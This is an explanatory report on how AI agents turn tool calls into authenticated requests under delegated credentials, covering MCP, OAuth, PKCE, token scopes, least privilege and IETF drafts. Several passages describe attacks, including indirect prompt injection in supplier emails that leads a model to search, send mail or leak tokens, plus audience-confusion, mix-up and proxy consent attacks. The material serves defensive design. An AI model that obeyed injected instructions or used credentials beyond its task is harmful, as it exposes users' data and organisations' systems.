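# Tool Calls by AI Agents Under Delegated Credentials: Privilege Misuse, Data Exfiltration and Access Control

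## Agents, tools, credentials and permissions

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by operating other software. It may search a mailbox, query a database, run a script or place an order, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Most useful software requires a login, so a person or organisation has to give the agent a credential, which is data that proves identity or permission to a service, such as a password or an access key. The agent's requests then carry that person's or organisation's authority, and the services that receive them treat them as authorised. A credential proves that someone once granted access, but it is little evidence of whether they want a particular email sent or record deleted.

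An agent is a language model and an ordinary program, called the host, that together work through a task by repeated tool calls. The model only takes in and produces text, so it can draft an email but cannot send it. The host runs the model, gives it descriptions of the available tools, executes the calls it proposes, such as sending the email, and returns the results as text.

A tool is a function that the agent can call. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Tools also differ in reach. A narrow tool might only look up tickets in one company's system, while a web browser or code interpreter gives the agent access to almost anything a person could reach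 from a computer. Developers usually bundle tools into a tool server, a program that offers them to agents and passes the agents' calls to the underlying service. The most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of research on agent permissions, defines a tool call broadly, as any request made through the model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or send something. Looking up a calendar entry and making a bank transfer both count, and both need permission, even if a mistake with the calendar does less harm.

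An agent's tools, and the credentials that come with them, determine what it can do. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login, or a code-running tool with an access token. These options all give access to the same files, but they grant quite different amounts of power. The Drive tool offers whatever operations its developer built in. With a browser and the Google login, the agent can do almost anything the user could do in that account, including things unrelated to files.

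### The five parties to a call

In an invented example, Mara, an accounts clerk, asks her company's AI assistant to summarise this month's supplier invoices. Some arrived by email, and others are already in the finance database. The assistant can read her mail, send mail from her address, query the finance database, and run code, for example to add up columns. Five parties take part when the assistant makes a tool call.

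| Party | Role | In Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the task | Mara |
| Operator | Configures the agent, chooses its tools, arranges its credentials | Her employer |
| Agent | Proposes and executes tool calls | The assistant, a model and its host |
| Tool server | Offers tools and passes calls on | One program each for mail, the database and running code |
| Service | Holds the data or does the work | The mail system, the finance database, the machine that runs the code |

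Surapani and colleagues also describe five layers, but they give sub-agents, the helpers to which a main agent hands parts of a task, their own layer and combine everything at the receiving end of the call into one. In both schemes, the user and the operator are separate parties, and their permissions may differ. Mara may ask for something that company policy forbids, and her employer may have connected the assistant to tools that she has no right to use.

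In older kinds of applications, these roles are closely linked. When Mara clicks "send", the mail system receives a request tied to her login and to that click. With an agent, Mara states a goal, the model picks the action, the host holds the credential, and the mail system receives the resulting request. The model may have gone through several planning steps and read several documents between what Mara typed and that request.

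### How far tools and agents have spread

Nobody has a good count of the agents in use, but many of the tools made for them are public. Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for MCP servers and kept 19,388 of 73,338 candidates after removing documentation and unrelated code. These servers offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. About half of the tools only read data, and 36% take actions.

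Usage leans much further towards action tools, whose share of total use rose from 27% to 65% over the same 16 months, mainly because developers took up general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. "Use" here means package downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads measure installations rather than calls, and they miss tools that run on remote servers. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the figures are probably a better guide to what programmers are trying out than to routine use in other work, such as accounting.

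Meta's consumer agent, Muse, browses the web, sends email, books travel and shops. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up in the six weeks after its release on 8 September 2026. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with purchases averaging more than $200. The volume was high enough that Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

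OpenAI responded with Dots, which launched in late September. According to Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, each dot had its own cloud computer at launch and worked across the apps its user had connected, and the user set a goal and limits on what the dot could do alone. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. What a dot can do, such as send mail or buy things, depends on which accounts its user gives it access to.

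Ortiz (2026) noted in *Dots opens up* that dots can sign in to websites with logins from a password manager, so the website checks the user's own credential. The user must still approve some actions, including purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television has dropped in price and starts a refund request only after the user agrees.

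### Who is asking, and whether they may

A teacher at a school gate recognises the neighbour who has come to collect a child, because they have met many times. The teacher still checks the list of names that the parents left with the school to see whether the neighbour may take the child home.

Recognising the neighbour is authentication, and checking the list is authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and is therefore accountable for what is done with them. Later writers, including Surapani and colleagues, also use "authorisation" for the check made at the moment of the request.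 In the school example, the word therefore covers both the parents writing the name down and the teacher looking it up.

Identity and permission are easy to confuse because one credential often serves to establish both. Suppose Mara's mail system receives a request to forward an invoice. The credential shows that the request comes from the assistant, acting on Mara's account. It doesn't show whether Mara has allowed the assistant to forward invoices, or whether forwarding this one is relevant to the summary she asked for. Surapani and colleagues observe that an ordinary permission to send mail records neither the recipient nor the task, so it can't establish that relevance either.

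The model's proposal to forward the invoice does not establish that forwarding it is permitted either, because some of the text the model based that proposal on may have come from strangers. Surapani and colleagues assume that models are unreliable judges of permission, not that they are malicious. They would have every system treat a model's output as one input to the authorisation decision and leave the decision itself to other software.

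### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about large computers shared by many people with different access rights. In one of their examples, an airline reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for certain flights. No one at the time had a method for building large systems without flaws, and there is still no general one. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore collected eight design principles that experience had shown to help. Two of them come up often in work on AI agents.

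The principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits damage, because a program that goes wrong can harm only what it has permission to access. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine. Mara's request requires read access to some emails and to the invoice records, but not permission to send mail or access to the rest of the finance database. The assistant has all of that anyway, because her employer set it up for whatever she might ask. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, which does the same job every month and whose permissions an administrator can work out in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows beforehand exactly which permissions a task will require.

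Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." It requires a dependable way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of the usual shortcut of checking once and remembering the answer. If Mara moves to the marketing department on Thursday, a finance database that still relies on Monday's check will continue to accept her assistant's requests. For agents, Surapani and colleagues take the principle to mean deciding whether to authorize each tool call, instead of relying on a broad credential that the operator issues at the start and no one reviews again.

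A third principle from the same list is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. If a designer forgets a rule, the system will block something legitimate and users will complain. When access is open by default, a forgotten rule leaves a hole that may go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, meaning that a design that breaks one deserves a second look.

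### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

The list at the school gate is an access control list, one of two basic ways to record a permission. The guard, here the teacher, keeps the names of those who may have access, and a visitor has to prove an identity that appears on the list. The school could instead print a collection card for each child and hand the child over to whoever presents it. The computing equivalent of this card is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it in some stated way. With a capability, a program gets access by holding the reference rather than by proving its identity.

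A list has to be checked at every request, but the guard can see from it who is responsible. A card is quick to check and easy to pass on, which helps when a parent is ill and a grandmother has to step in at short notice, but it also means that anyone who finds a lost card can use it. The teacher who accepts a card doesn't know how the bearer got it, so it may be hard to find out afterwards who is to blame. Saltzer and Schroeder found that most real systems combined the two. These systems checked a list at the front door to establish what a person was allowed to do, then issued temporary tickets for the inner doors.

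The access tokens that agents use today, many of which are issued under a standard called OAuth, resemble those temporary tickets but are usually broader. A capability in the strict sense would name the specific objects, such as fourteen particular invoice emails, and allow only reading them. A typical token allows a class of operations, such as reading files, across a whole account.

A program has ambient authority when it can perform any permitted action just by naming an object and an operation. The permission comes from the program's surroundings, usually the identity it runs under, and nothing in the request shows where that permission came from. Most computers work this way. A word processor that Mara starts on her laptop can open any file she can open, including files she doesn't intend to edit, just by giving the file's name. Such a program also has no good way to separate the rights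 it holds for different people, so it can become a confused deputy, a program led to use its own legitimate authority for a party not entitled to it. A program that works with capabilities can handle each request using only the references that came with it.

Mara's assistant is in the same position as the word processor. The model specifies an operation and an object, and the call carries the credential her employer arranged, whatever the object is. If that credential covers every table in the finance database, the model can turn a query for supplier invoices into a query for staff salaries just by changing the table name.

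## How a tool call becomes an authenticated request

To summarise the month's supplier invoices, Mara's assistant has to search her mail, query the finance database and run a short script that adds up the amounts. Each step is a tool call that uses a different kind of authority. The mail search is the easiest to follow because it carries an access token that the receiving server can inspect.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop of tool calls that continues until the model or the agent's own code ends the task. Their text, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It treats the model as something outside the agent that the agent consults, so "agent" in the draft refers only to the host.

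### The model's call

The host first asks each tool server for a list of its tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that covers listing and calling tools, each entry contains a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The server may tailor the list to the credential on the request, leaving out tools the caller has no permission to use.

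The host adds these entries to Mara's request in the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from. The model's only information about the mail tool is the tool's entry, which the tool server's developer wrote. An entry can also include annotations about the tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a server the host trusts, since a developer can label a tool as harmless when it isn't.

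Tool names are unique only within one server. If the mail server and the finance server both offered a tool called `search`, the host would have to tell them apart, for example by adding the server's name to the start of each tool's name. A mix-up would send Mara's query to the wrong system, possibly with the wrong credential.

With the request and the tool list in its context, the model produces something like this:

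```json
{
  "name": "search_mail",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "invoice",
    "after": "2026-11-01",
    "before": "2026-11-30"
  }
}
```

Model providers format tool calls differently, but a call is essentially a tool name and its arguments. At this point it is only text, and nothing has happened in Mara's mailbox. It contains no password, key or token, because the model doesn't need one to write it.

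The host parses the text, matches the name to a tool on its list and checks the arguments against the schema. It can also pause and ask Mara to approve the call. The Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that hosts show the user the arguments before sending them. It leaves the design of the user interface to developers.

### The request and its token

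The host now turns the model's call into a request to the tool server and adds the access token. If the server runs on another machine, the request travels over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. In the format set out in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), Mara's search looks roughly like this (the names under `_meta` have a longer prefix in practice):

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
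Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_mail

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_mail",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "invoice",
      "after": "2026-11-01",
      "before": "2026-11-30"
    },
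    "_meta": {
      "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "clientInfo": { "name": "OfficeAssistant", "version": "1.0.0" },
      "clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The model wrote the tool name and the arguments, and the host added everything else. An authorisation server issues the token once a user or company has approved the access. "Bearer" means that the tool server accepts the token from whoever presents it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires the host to send the token with every request and forbids putting it in the query part of the web address, which servers often log.

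Until July 2026, a host and a tool server could open a session and treat later requests as part of it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of these sessions as a major change in the current version, so a server must now be able to interpret each request without relying on earlier ones. The main motive was reliability, since any copy of a server can now answer any request. The change also affects access control, because it removes one reason to check a caller once and remember the result, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

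The tool name appears in the headers at the top of the request and again in the body. The copy in the headers is for gateways, which are programs that filter or route traffic between hosts and tool servers. In this version of the protocol, a gateway can authorise a call on the headers alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool server must reject any request in which the two copies differ, because otherwise a gateway might approve one tool and the server run another. A gateway that reads only the headers could let the assistant search mail and stop it from sending any, but it couldn't distinguish a search for "invoice" from a search for "salary" unless the tool's developer had marked that argument for copying into the headers too.

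When the request arrives, the tool server must confirm that the token is genuine and current, and that the authorisation server issued it for this tool server. If the token is invalid or expired, the tool server returns HTTP error 401. If the token is valid but doesn't cover the operation, the tool server should return error 403 and list the scopes the call needs. The host can then try to get a broader token.

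This applies only if the tool server uses the optional authorisation scheme in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP separately requires every server to have "proper access controls" but leaves developers to decide what is proper. A server that accepts calls from anyone on the company network might or might not meet that requirement, depending on who judges it.

If the mail tool server accepts the request, it must then send a second request to the mail system behind it. The Model Context Protocol prohibits the server from passing on the token it received, and Kasselman and colleagues call such forwarding an anti-pattern that makes theft more likely. The server needs a separate credential for the mail system, which it can get by exchanging the first token for a new one. The mail system runs its own check on the second request, and the information it receives about Mara and her assistant depends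 on what the second credential contains.

The matching messages come back as text, and the host adds them to the model's context. If the call fails because of an error the model could fix, such as an impossible date, the result contains an explanation, and the model can try again with different arguments.

Suppose the search finds fourteen messages and returns an identifier for each. To open a message, the model copies that message's identifier into the next call. The Model Context Protocol discusses a similar case, in which a tool returns a reference to a shopping basket. It advises servers that authenticate their callers to treat the reference as "a name, not a capability". The server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. Without that check, anyone who learned or guessed an identifier could open the item it refers to.

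### What the service can and cannot see

In many systems, the token is a short signed document that the receiving server can read. According to Kasselman and colleagues, it usually includes the agent's identity, the user the agent acts for, the service the token is meant for and the scope. They require the receiving server to use both the agent's and the user's identities when deciding whether to allow access. Other tokens are strings that contain none of this information, so the receiving server has to query the authorisation server for it.

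| Information in the request | In Mara's search | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| User, agent, intended server, scope and expiry time | Mara, the assistant, the mail tool server, reading mail, one hour | Authorisation server, through the token |
| Tool and arguments | `search_mail`, "invoice", 1 to 30 November | Model |
| Name and version of the calling program | OfficeAssistant 1.0.0 | Host |

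Only the information in the first row comes from someone other than the agent. It establishes that the assistant may read Mara's mail, and the second row shows which mail it is requesting. Nothing in the request shows why the assistant made it. Mara may have asked for the invoices, or a sentence in a supplier's email may have led the model to look for them through indirect prompt injection (instructions placed in content that an agent reads). The tool server would receive the same request either way. Mara's words, the emails the model had read and any reasoning it wrote stay with the host.

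Surapani and colleagues describe the missing information with two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it may go. They argue that a decision about a tool call needs both, because the first determines what authority is available and the second whether the content behind the call is entitled to use it. An access token summarises part of the first graph, but the standard fields of an MCP request contain nothing from the second. A tool server therefore cannot use those fields to check whether the content behind a call is entitled to the token's authority.

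An extra field for the reason for a call would help little if the model filled it in, because text that misled the model about the call could also mislead it about the reason. The IETF draft has no such field. It calls the agent's task its "mission", notes that people usually express missions in ordinary language, and leaves how to translate a mission into permissions out of scope.

Mara's own approval may be just as invisible to the service. If the assistant asks her to approve the search, she does so on her screen, and the request that follows looks like any other. Kasselman and colleagues therefore do not count an on-screen confirmation as authorisation. They want the host to turn it into a fresh approval from the authorisation server that the service can verify. The existing protocol they suggest for this was not designed for confirmations in the middle of a task, and they say more standards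 work may be needed.

Logs have a similar gap. The draft sets out a minimum record for each authorisation decision, including the agent, the user, the tool or resource, the action requested, the outcome and an identifier that links related requests. This record could show an investigator that the assistant searched Mara's mail at 10:42 with a valid token. To learn why, they would need the host's record of everything the model had read by then, which might run to tens of thousands of words with nothing to mark the sentence that prompted the search.

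### API calls, executed code and database queries

The mail search is an API call, a request for one of a fixed set of operations that a service offers to other programs. The call's token identifies a user, and the service defines what each operation does. The assistant's other two calls are harder to check.

To add up the amounts, the model writes a script and passes it as the argument of a tool that runs code. The call may carry a token that lets the assistant use that tool, but the script's access depends on where it runs. The script starts with a copy of its parent process's environment variables, named settings that often include keys and passwords. It also has ambient authority over its user account's files and can contact any machine the network allows. A rented cloud computer often has a role, an identity that the cloud provider attaches to it, and programs on that computer can obtain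 temporary credentials for the role without a password.

The script needs none of this to add up a column of figures, but it gets it all unless someone has removed it. If the script contacted the company's file storage, the storage service would receive a request from the computer's role, with nothing to identify Mara, the assistant or the tool call. Tool servers have the same problem when they run as ordinary programs. Surapani and colleagues cite Bühler and colleagues, who found that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host machine.

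Checking the script before it runs helps only partly. Although the code tool receives the full text, no general method can determine from a program's text everything it will do. Developers therefore tend to restrict what the code can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few files, no keys and little or no network access.

The finance database falls somewhere in between. A database checks permissions against the role under which a program opened its connection. Tool servers commonly open a few connections under one role and use them for every caller, so the database may identify the caller only as "finance tool". The call's argument is a query, a small program usually written in SQL. It can filter records, combine tables and calculate totals, and it can change or delete data if the role allows that. An example in the Model Context Protocol is a tool called `execute_sql`,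 which takes a region and a query. Of these, only the region is copied into the headers. A gateway that reads only headers would therefore get the same tool name and region whether the query counted invoices or deleted them.

The database itself has much more information about a query, because it has to analyse the query before running it. This analysis identifies the tables and columns involved, which the database can compare with the role's permissions. If an administrator gives the assistant a role that can read only the invoice table, the assistant cannot use it to read staff salaries, whatever query the model writes. To apply rules specific to Mara, the database would also need the tool server to pass on her identity.

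| Kind of call | In Mara's task | Whose authority it uses | How finely the service can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API call | Search mail | Mara's, which the assistant holds through an access token | By user, agent and operation, within whatever limits the token's scope sets |
| Executed code | Add up amounts | The environment's: its user account, files, stored keys, cloud role and network access | Barely at all in advance; each service that the code contacts sees only the credential it uses there |
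| Database query | Find invoice records | The connection role's, which many users may share | By table and column, and sometimes by row, but usually for the role and not for Mara |

An agent with all three kinds of tools can do anything the least restricted one allows. Mara's employer might issue a read-only mail token, but the token would offer little protection if the code tool ran on a computer whose role can read every mailbox in the company.

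Tool servers can also ask for confirmation in the middle of a call. The server returns a question instead of a result, and the host resends the original call with the answer attached. In Model Context Protocol's July announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said this would let Supabase's tools check with the user before running a query that deletes data. The server can base its question on the query itself, which a gateway can't see from headers alone. The answer comes through the host, so the server has to rely on the host to have asked a person.

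### Keeping the credential away from the model

In Mara's mail search, the host added the token after the model had finished writing. The IETF draft requires this separation by stating that the model "MUST NOT have access" to the agent's credentials or to any that its tools and services need. A model can repeat anything in its context, and its output ends up in emails, search queries and other tool arguments. If a token were in the context, an instruction hidden in a supplier's email might get the model to include the token in a message. Keeping the token out of the context prevents this leak, and the model can write every call without it.

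The separation was not explicit at first. The draft first circulated in March 2026, and in early June Yaron Sheffer reviewed a working copy for the IETF's group on workload identity. Sheffer called the model the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection and asked for an outright ban, so that the decision would not be left to individual developers. The 6 July version includes such a ban.

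The ban does more to keep credentials secret than to prevent their misuse. The model can't send a token itself, but it can propose a call, and a host that approves every well-formed call will attach the token and send it. The ban therefore stops the model from using credentials, as Kasselman and colleagues say it does, only in a narrow sense. Bu (2026), replying to Sheffer on the group's mailing list, suggested going further by putting credentials and signing keys behind a separate component with its own policy. This component would receive a limited request from the model's side and could refuse it. Even if an email had misled the model, the component would still apply its own rules. How much this helps depends on those rules, since a policy that lets the assistant send any email wouldn't block one it was misled into sending.

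Code tools can undo the separation. A script running in an environment that holds a key can read the key, and whatever the script prints returns to the model as a result. To follow the draft's rule, an operator therefore has to keep keys out of any environment where the model's code runs, as well as out of the text the host gives the model.

The draft treats an agent as a workload, which *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines as "software executing for a specific purpose". Companies already issue identities and short-lived credentials to programs in their data centres, and the draft applies the same methods to agents. Mara's assistant would get its own identifier, so a service could distinguish the assistant acting for Mara from Mara herself. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about,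 argues that the necessary standards already exist but that developers lack a way to put them together.

Sheffer thought this worked well for software that a company builds and runs itself, but much less well for agents it buys or rents. Mara's employer may be unable to verify what an outside vendor's agent is running, or to give the agent an identity in the company's own system. Carleton (2026) addressed part of this problem in an August draft that adapts the approach to agent platforms that connect to other companies' online services.

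By 9 September 2026, the IETF's document register listed the July draft by Kasselman and colleagues as adopted by the workload identity group, WIMSE, and replaced by a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but the text is not a standard. The group can still change any of it, including the ban on giving models access to credentials.

### Local tool servers

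Many tool servers run on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the usual arrangement, called stdio, in which the host starts the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages through standard input and output. Because this involves no HTTP request, there is no header to carry a token. The current Model Context Protocol advises such servers to take credentials from the environment instead of using its authorisation scheme.

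If Mara's mail tool ran this way on her laptop, the host might start the tool server with a mail key in an environment variable. Her search would reach the server with the same tool name and arguments as before, but with no token to validate. The server would accept the request because it came from the host that started the server. The mail system would be the first to check a credential, when the server presented the key.

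The server can read the variable without the host copying it into the model's context, so the key can still be kept from the model. But the key is often a fixed one that someone pasted into a settings file. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed keys for agents because such keys tend to last a long time, are hard to replace, work for anyone who has a copy and don't identify the agent using them. With such a key, the mail system may be unable to distinguish Mara's assistant from any other program on her laptop that has read the settings file.

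## How a person or organisation grants an agent access

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to paste a fixed key into a settings file. OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens, takes more work to set up, but with it Mara doesn't have to give her assistant a password or a permanent key. She approves a stated kind of access on a web page, and the assistant receives a token for that access. Her employer can also give the assistant its own account without involving Mara.

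### The authorisation-code flow

The first time the assistant tries to use the mail tool server, it sends a request without a token, and the server refuses with error 401. Under the MCP authorisation rules, the assistant uses this refusal to find a short document that names the authorisation server, which here is the company's login system. The assistant also needs a client ID, which the authorisation server uses to identify the program requesting access.

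The assistant then opens the authorisation server's page in Mara's browser. Mara logs in there, so the assistant never handles her password. A consent screen shows her which program is requesting access and what it would be allowed to do, such as read her mail, and she approves or declines.

If she approves, the authorisation server sends her browser back to the assistant's redirect address with a short code attached. The assistant exchanges this code for a token in a separate request, so the token never passes through the browser.

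The code does pass through the browser, however, and another program on Mara's laptop might intercept it. A website could guard against this by sending a secret of its own along with the code. A program that runs on people's laptops can't keep such a secret, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract it. OAuth's solution is a proof key, usually called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Before opening the browser, the assistant generates a long random string, the verifier, and calculates a second string from it:

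`challenge = SHA-256(verifier)`

SHA-256 is a hash function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The assistant includes only the challenge in its request for consent. When it redeems the code, it sends the verifier. The authorisation server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who has intercepted both the code and the challenge still lacks the verifier needed to redeem the code.

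PKCE also has a weaker variant, "plain", in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who sees the first request learns the verifier. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires hosts to use the hashed version whenever they can, and to stop if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

The authorisation server exchanges the code and the verifier for an access token and often a refresh token. The access token should expire soon. The refresh token lets the assistant obtain new access tokens without asking Mara again. For programs that can't store a secret securely, the authorisation server must replace the refresh token regularly, which limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Even with these replacements, the assistant can keep its access for months after a single approval.

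### What the token limits

The contents of Mara's access token might look like this, although in practice several of the values would be full web addresses:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "mara",
  "client_id": "office-assistant",
  "aud": "mail-tool-server",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "exp": 1796038200
}
```

The first field names the issuer, the authorisation server that signed the token. The signature prevents the assistant from editing the other fields, each of which sets a different limit.

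| Field | In Mara's token | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Mara | Whose access the assistant can use: it should reach nothing that Mara couldn't reach herself |
| `client_id` (client) | The assistant | Which program the grant covers, so the company can cut off the assistant without locking Mara out |
| `aud` (audience) | The mail tool server | Where the token works |
| `scope` | Reading mail | Which class of operations it allows |
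| `exp` (expiry) | 11:30 UTC on 30 November 2026 | How long it works |

All of this depends on the receiving server checking the fields. The client field records which program the authorisation server issued the token to, but it doesn't prove that the same program is using it, because a bearer token works for any program that has a copy.

### Agent accounts and static keys

Some tasks, such as matching invoices with payments every night, run without a user present to approve access on a consent screen. For these, OAuth has the client-credentials grant, in which the agent proves its own identity to the authorisation server and receives a token for its own account. An administrator decides in advance what that account may do. Kasselman and colleagues want agents to prove their identity with short-lived credentials rather than a stored secret that stays the same for years.

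An account like this becomes awkward once people start sending requests to the agent. If Mara and a colleague in marketing both ask the nightly agent about a payment, the finance database receives the same identity both times and can't apply their different permissions. The agent would have to enforce those permissions itself.

A static API key, a fixed key that people paste into settings files, is simpler still. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that such keys are common where a server has one user or an administrator sets up access by hand. Static keys offer no standard way for a user to log in and consent.

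| | User grant (authorisation code) | Agent's own account (client credentials) | Static API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Short for the access token, longer for the refresh token | Short, but the agent can get another token at any time | Until someone replaces it |
| Narrowness | The scopes the user approved, within the user's own permissions | The scopes an administrator set, which must cover all the agent's tasks | Whatever the service attaches to the key, often a whole account |
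| Revocability | The user or company can end one agent's access for one user | The company can disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone | Someone must cancel the key and update every program that uses it |
| User identified | Yes | No | Usually not |

A user grant is the better choice when an agent works for one person, but many organisations don't use one. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. These figures describe organisations' general practice and don't measure how much a given key can access.

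### The MCP rules since July 2026

Zhou and colleagues trace how the MCP authorisation rules developed. The first version, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers because its designers had mostly local tools in mind. Later versions added OAuth with PKCE in March 2025 and audience checks in June 2025. The version of 28 July 2026 keeps authorisation optional but makes the rules stricter for those who use it.

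Two rules tie each token to one destination. First, the host must name the tool server it wants to use, both when it asks for consent and when it redeems the code. In Model Context Protocol, it does this with the `resource` parameter. Second, the tool server must reject any token issued for a different server. Suppose Mara's assistant also uses a travel-booking server run by an outside vendor, and this server relies on the same company login. Without this audience check, the vendor could take the token it received for a hotel booking and present it to another of the company's tool servers, which might accept it because it is genuine and unexpired. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, considers this kind of confusion the most common exploit in production systems.

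The host must name the target tool server even if the authorisation server doesn't support the parameter, but this achieves little alone. An authorisation server that ignores the parameter may issue a token that isn't tied to any particular tool server. The tool server must then find another way to confirm that the token was meant for it, or refuse the request.

The July version also addresses mix-up attacks. A host may use dozens of authorisation servers, and an attacker might run one of them. An honest server issues a code, but the attacker gets the host to redeem it at the attacker's server. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the host sends the verifier along with the code. Hosts must now record which authorisation server they are dealing with before they open the browser, and compare that record with the issuer named in the response. However, authorisation servers "should" include the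 issuer but don't have to. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the host continues without the check.

The way programs get a client ID has also changed. Agents often connect to servers with no prior arrangement, so many servers let a program register itself on the spot, a process called dynamic client registration. Model Context Protocol now lists this as deprecated, and its preferred replacement uses a web address as the client ID. The program's developer publishes a document at that address with the program's name and permitted redirect addresses, and the authorisation server fetches it.

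This shows that the developer controls a certain web domain, but not which program on Mara's laptop is waiting at a local redirect address. A malicious program could point to the real assistant's document and receive the code in the assistant's place. The authorisation server must therefore display the host name of the redirect address on the consent screen. This protects Mara only if she notices the host name and knows what it should be.

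### How permissions accumulate during a task

When a tool server first refuses a request, it should list the scopes that the request needs, and the host should then ask for only those. If the server lists none, the host falls back to requesting every scope that the server publishes. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback because a general-purpose host lacks the domain knowledge, of mail or databases for example, to choose scopes itself, and the user and authorisation server can still decide what to allow. Yet in the same document's example of the danger of broad tokens, an attacker steals a token that has broad access because the server published every scope and the host requested them all. The fallback is reasonable only if the server's developer keeps the published list short, and the guidance lists publishing every scope as a common mistake.

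More scopes can follow later. Suppose Mara reads the summary and asks the assistant to reply to one supplier. Its token covers `mail.read`, so the tool server returns error 403 and names the missing scope, `mail.send`. The host goes back to the authorisation server for a new token, a procedure called step-up authorisation. It should request the union of two sets:

`new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the refusal`

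Here the host requests both `mail.read` and `mail.send`, because the tool server names only what the current operation needs and doesn't have to keep track of what the host already has. If the host requested `mail.send` alone, it might receive a token that could send mail but no longer read it.

The assistant's permissions can therefore grow at every step, and there is no matching procedure for removing them. It still holds `mail.send` after it has sent the reply, and a refresh token can let it keep that permission when it writes next month's summary. The union includes every scope the host has requested, even those it was not granted, so a permission that Mara turned down can reappear on the next consent screen. The authorisation server may grant less than the host requests, but someone has to configure it to do so.

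Tool servers can add to the growth. The guidance recommends that a server refusing an operation list both the scopes the operation needs and related ones that "commonly work together", to save users from repeated prompts. A server that asked for each permission separately would keep tokens narrower, but Mara would face more consent screens and might stop reading them.

Dissanayaka describes step-up as "still human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller". In an ordinary mail program, Mara would see the prompt because she had just clicked "reply", but here she sees it because the model proposed to send something. The prompt could look the same if an instruction hidden in an invoice had led the model to propose it.

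### When one party's consent serves another

A consent screen works only if the program Mara approves is the one that gets access. A different program can get access when several programs reach a service through a shared intermediary.

The MCP guidance describes an attack through a proxy, a tool server that connects many agents to an outside service such as a file-storage provider. The provider identifies the proxy by a single client ID, whichever agent is using it. When Mara approves access for her assistant, the provider stores a cookie in her browser recording that she has approved the proxy. An attacker can then register a different program with the same proxy and get Mara to follow a link. Because of the cookie, the provider skips the consent screen, and the attacker's program gains access to her files.

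The provider checked only that Mara had consented to the proxy as a whole. No one checked whether she had approved this particular program. The proxy can fix this by keeping its own record of the programs each user has approved, and by showing its own consent page before it sends the user on to the provider. That page must name the program, the scopes and the redirect address. The proxy must also check that the redirect address matches the registered one exactly, character by character, since a looser match could send the authorisation code to the wrong address.

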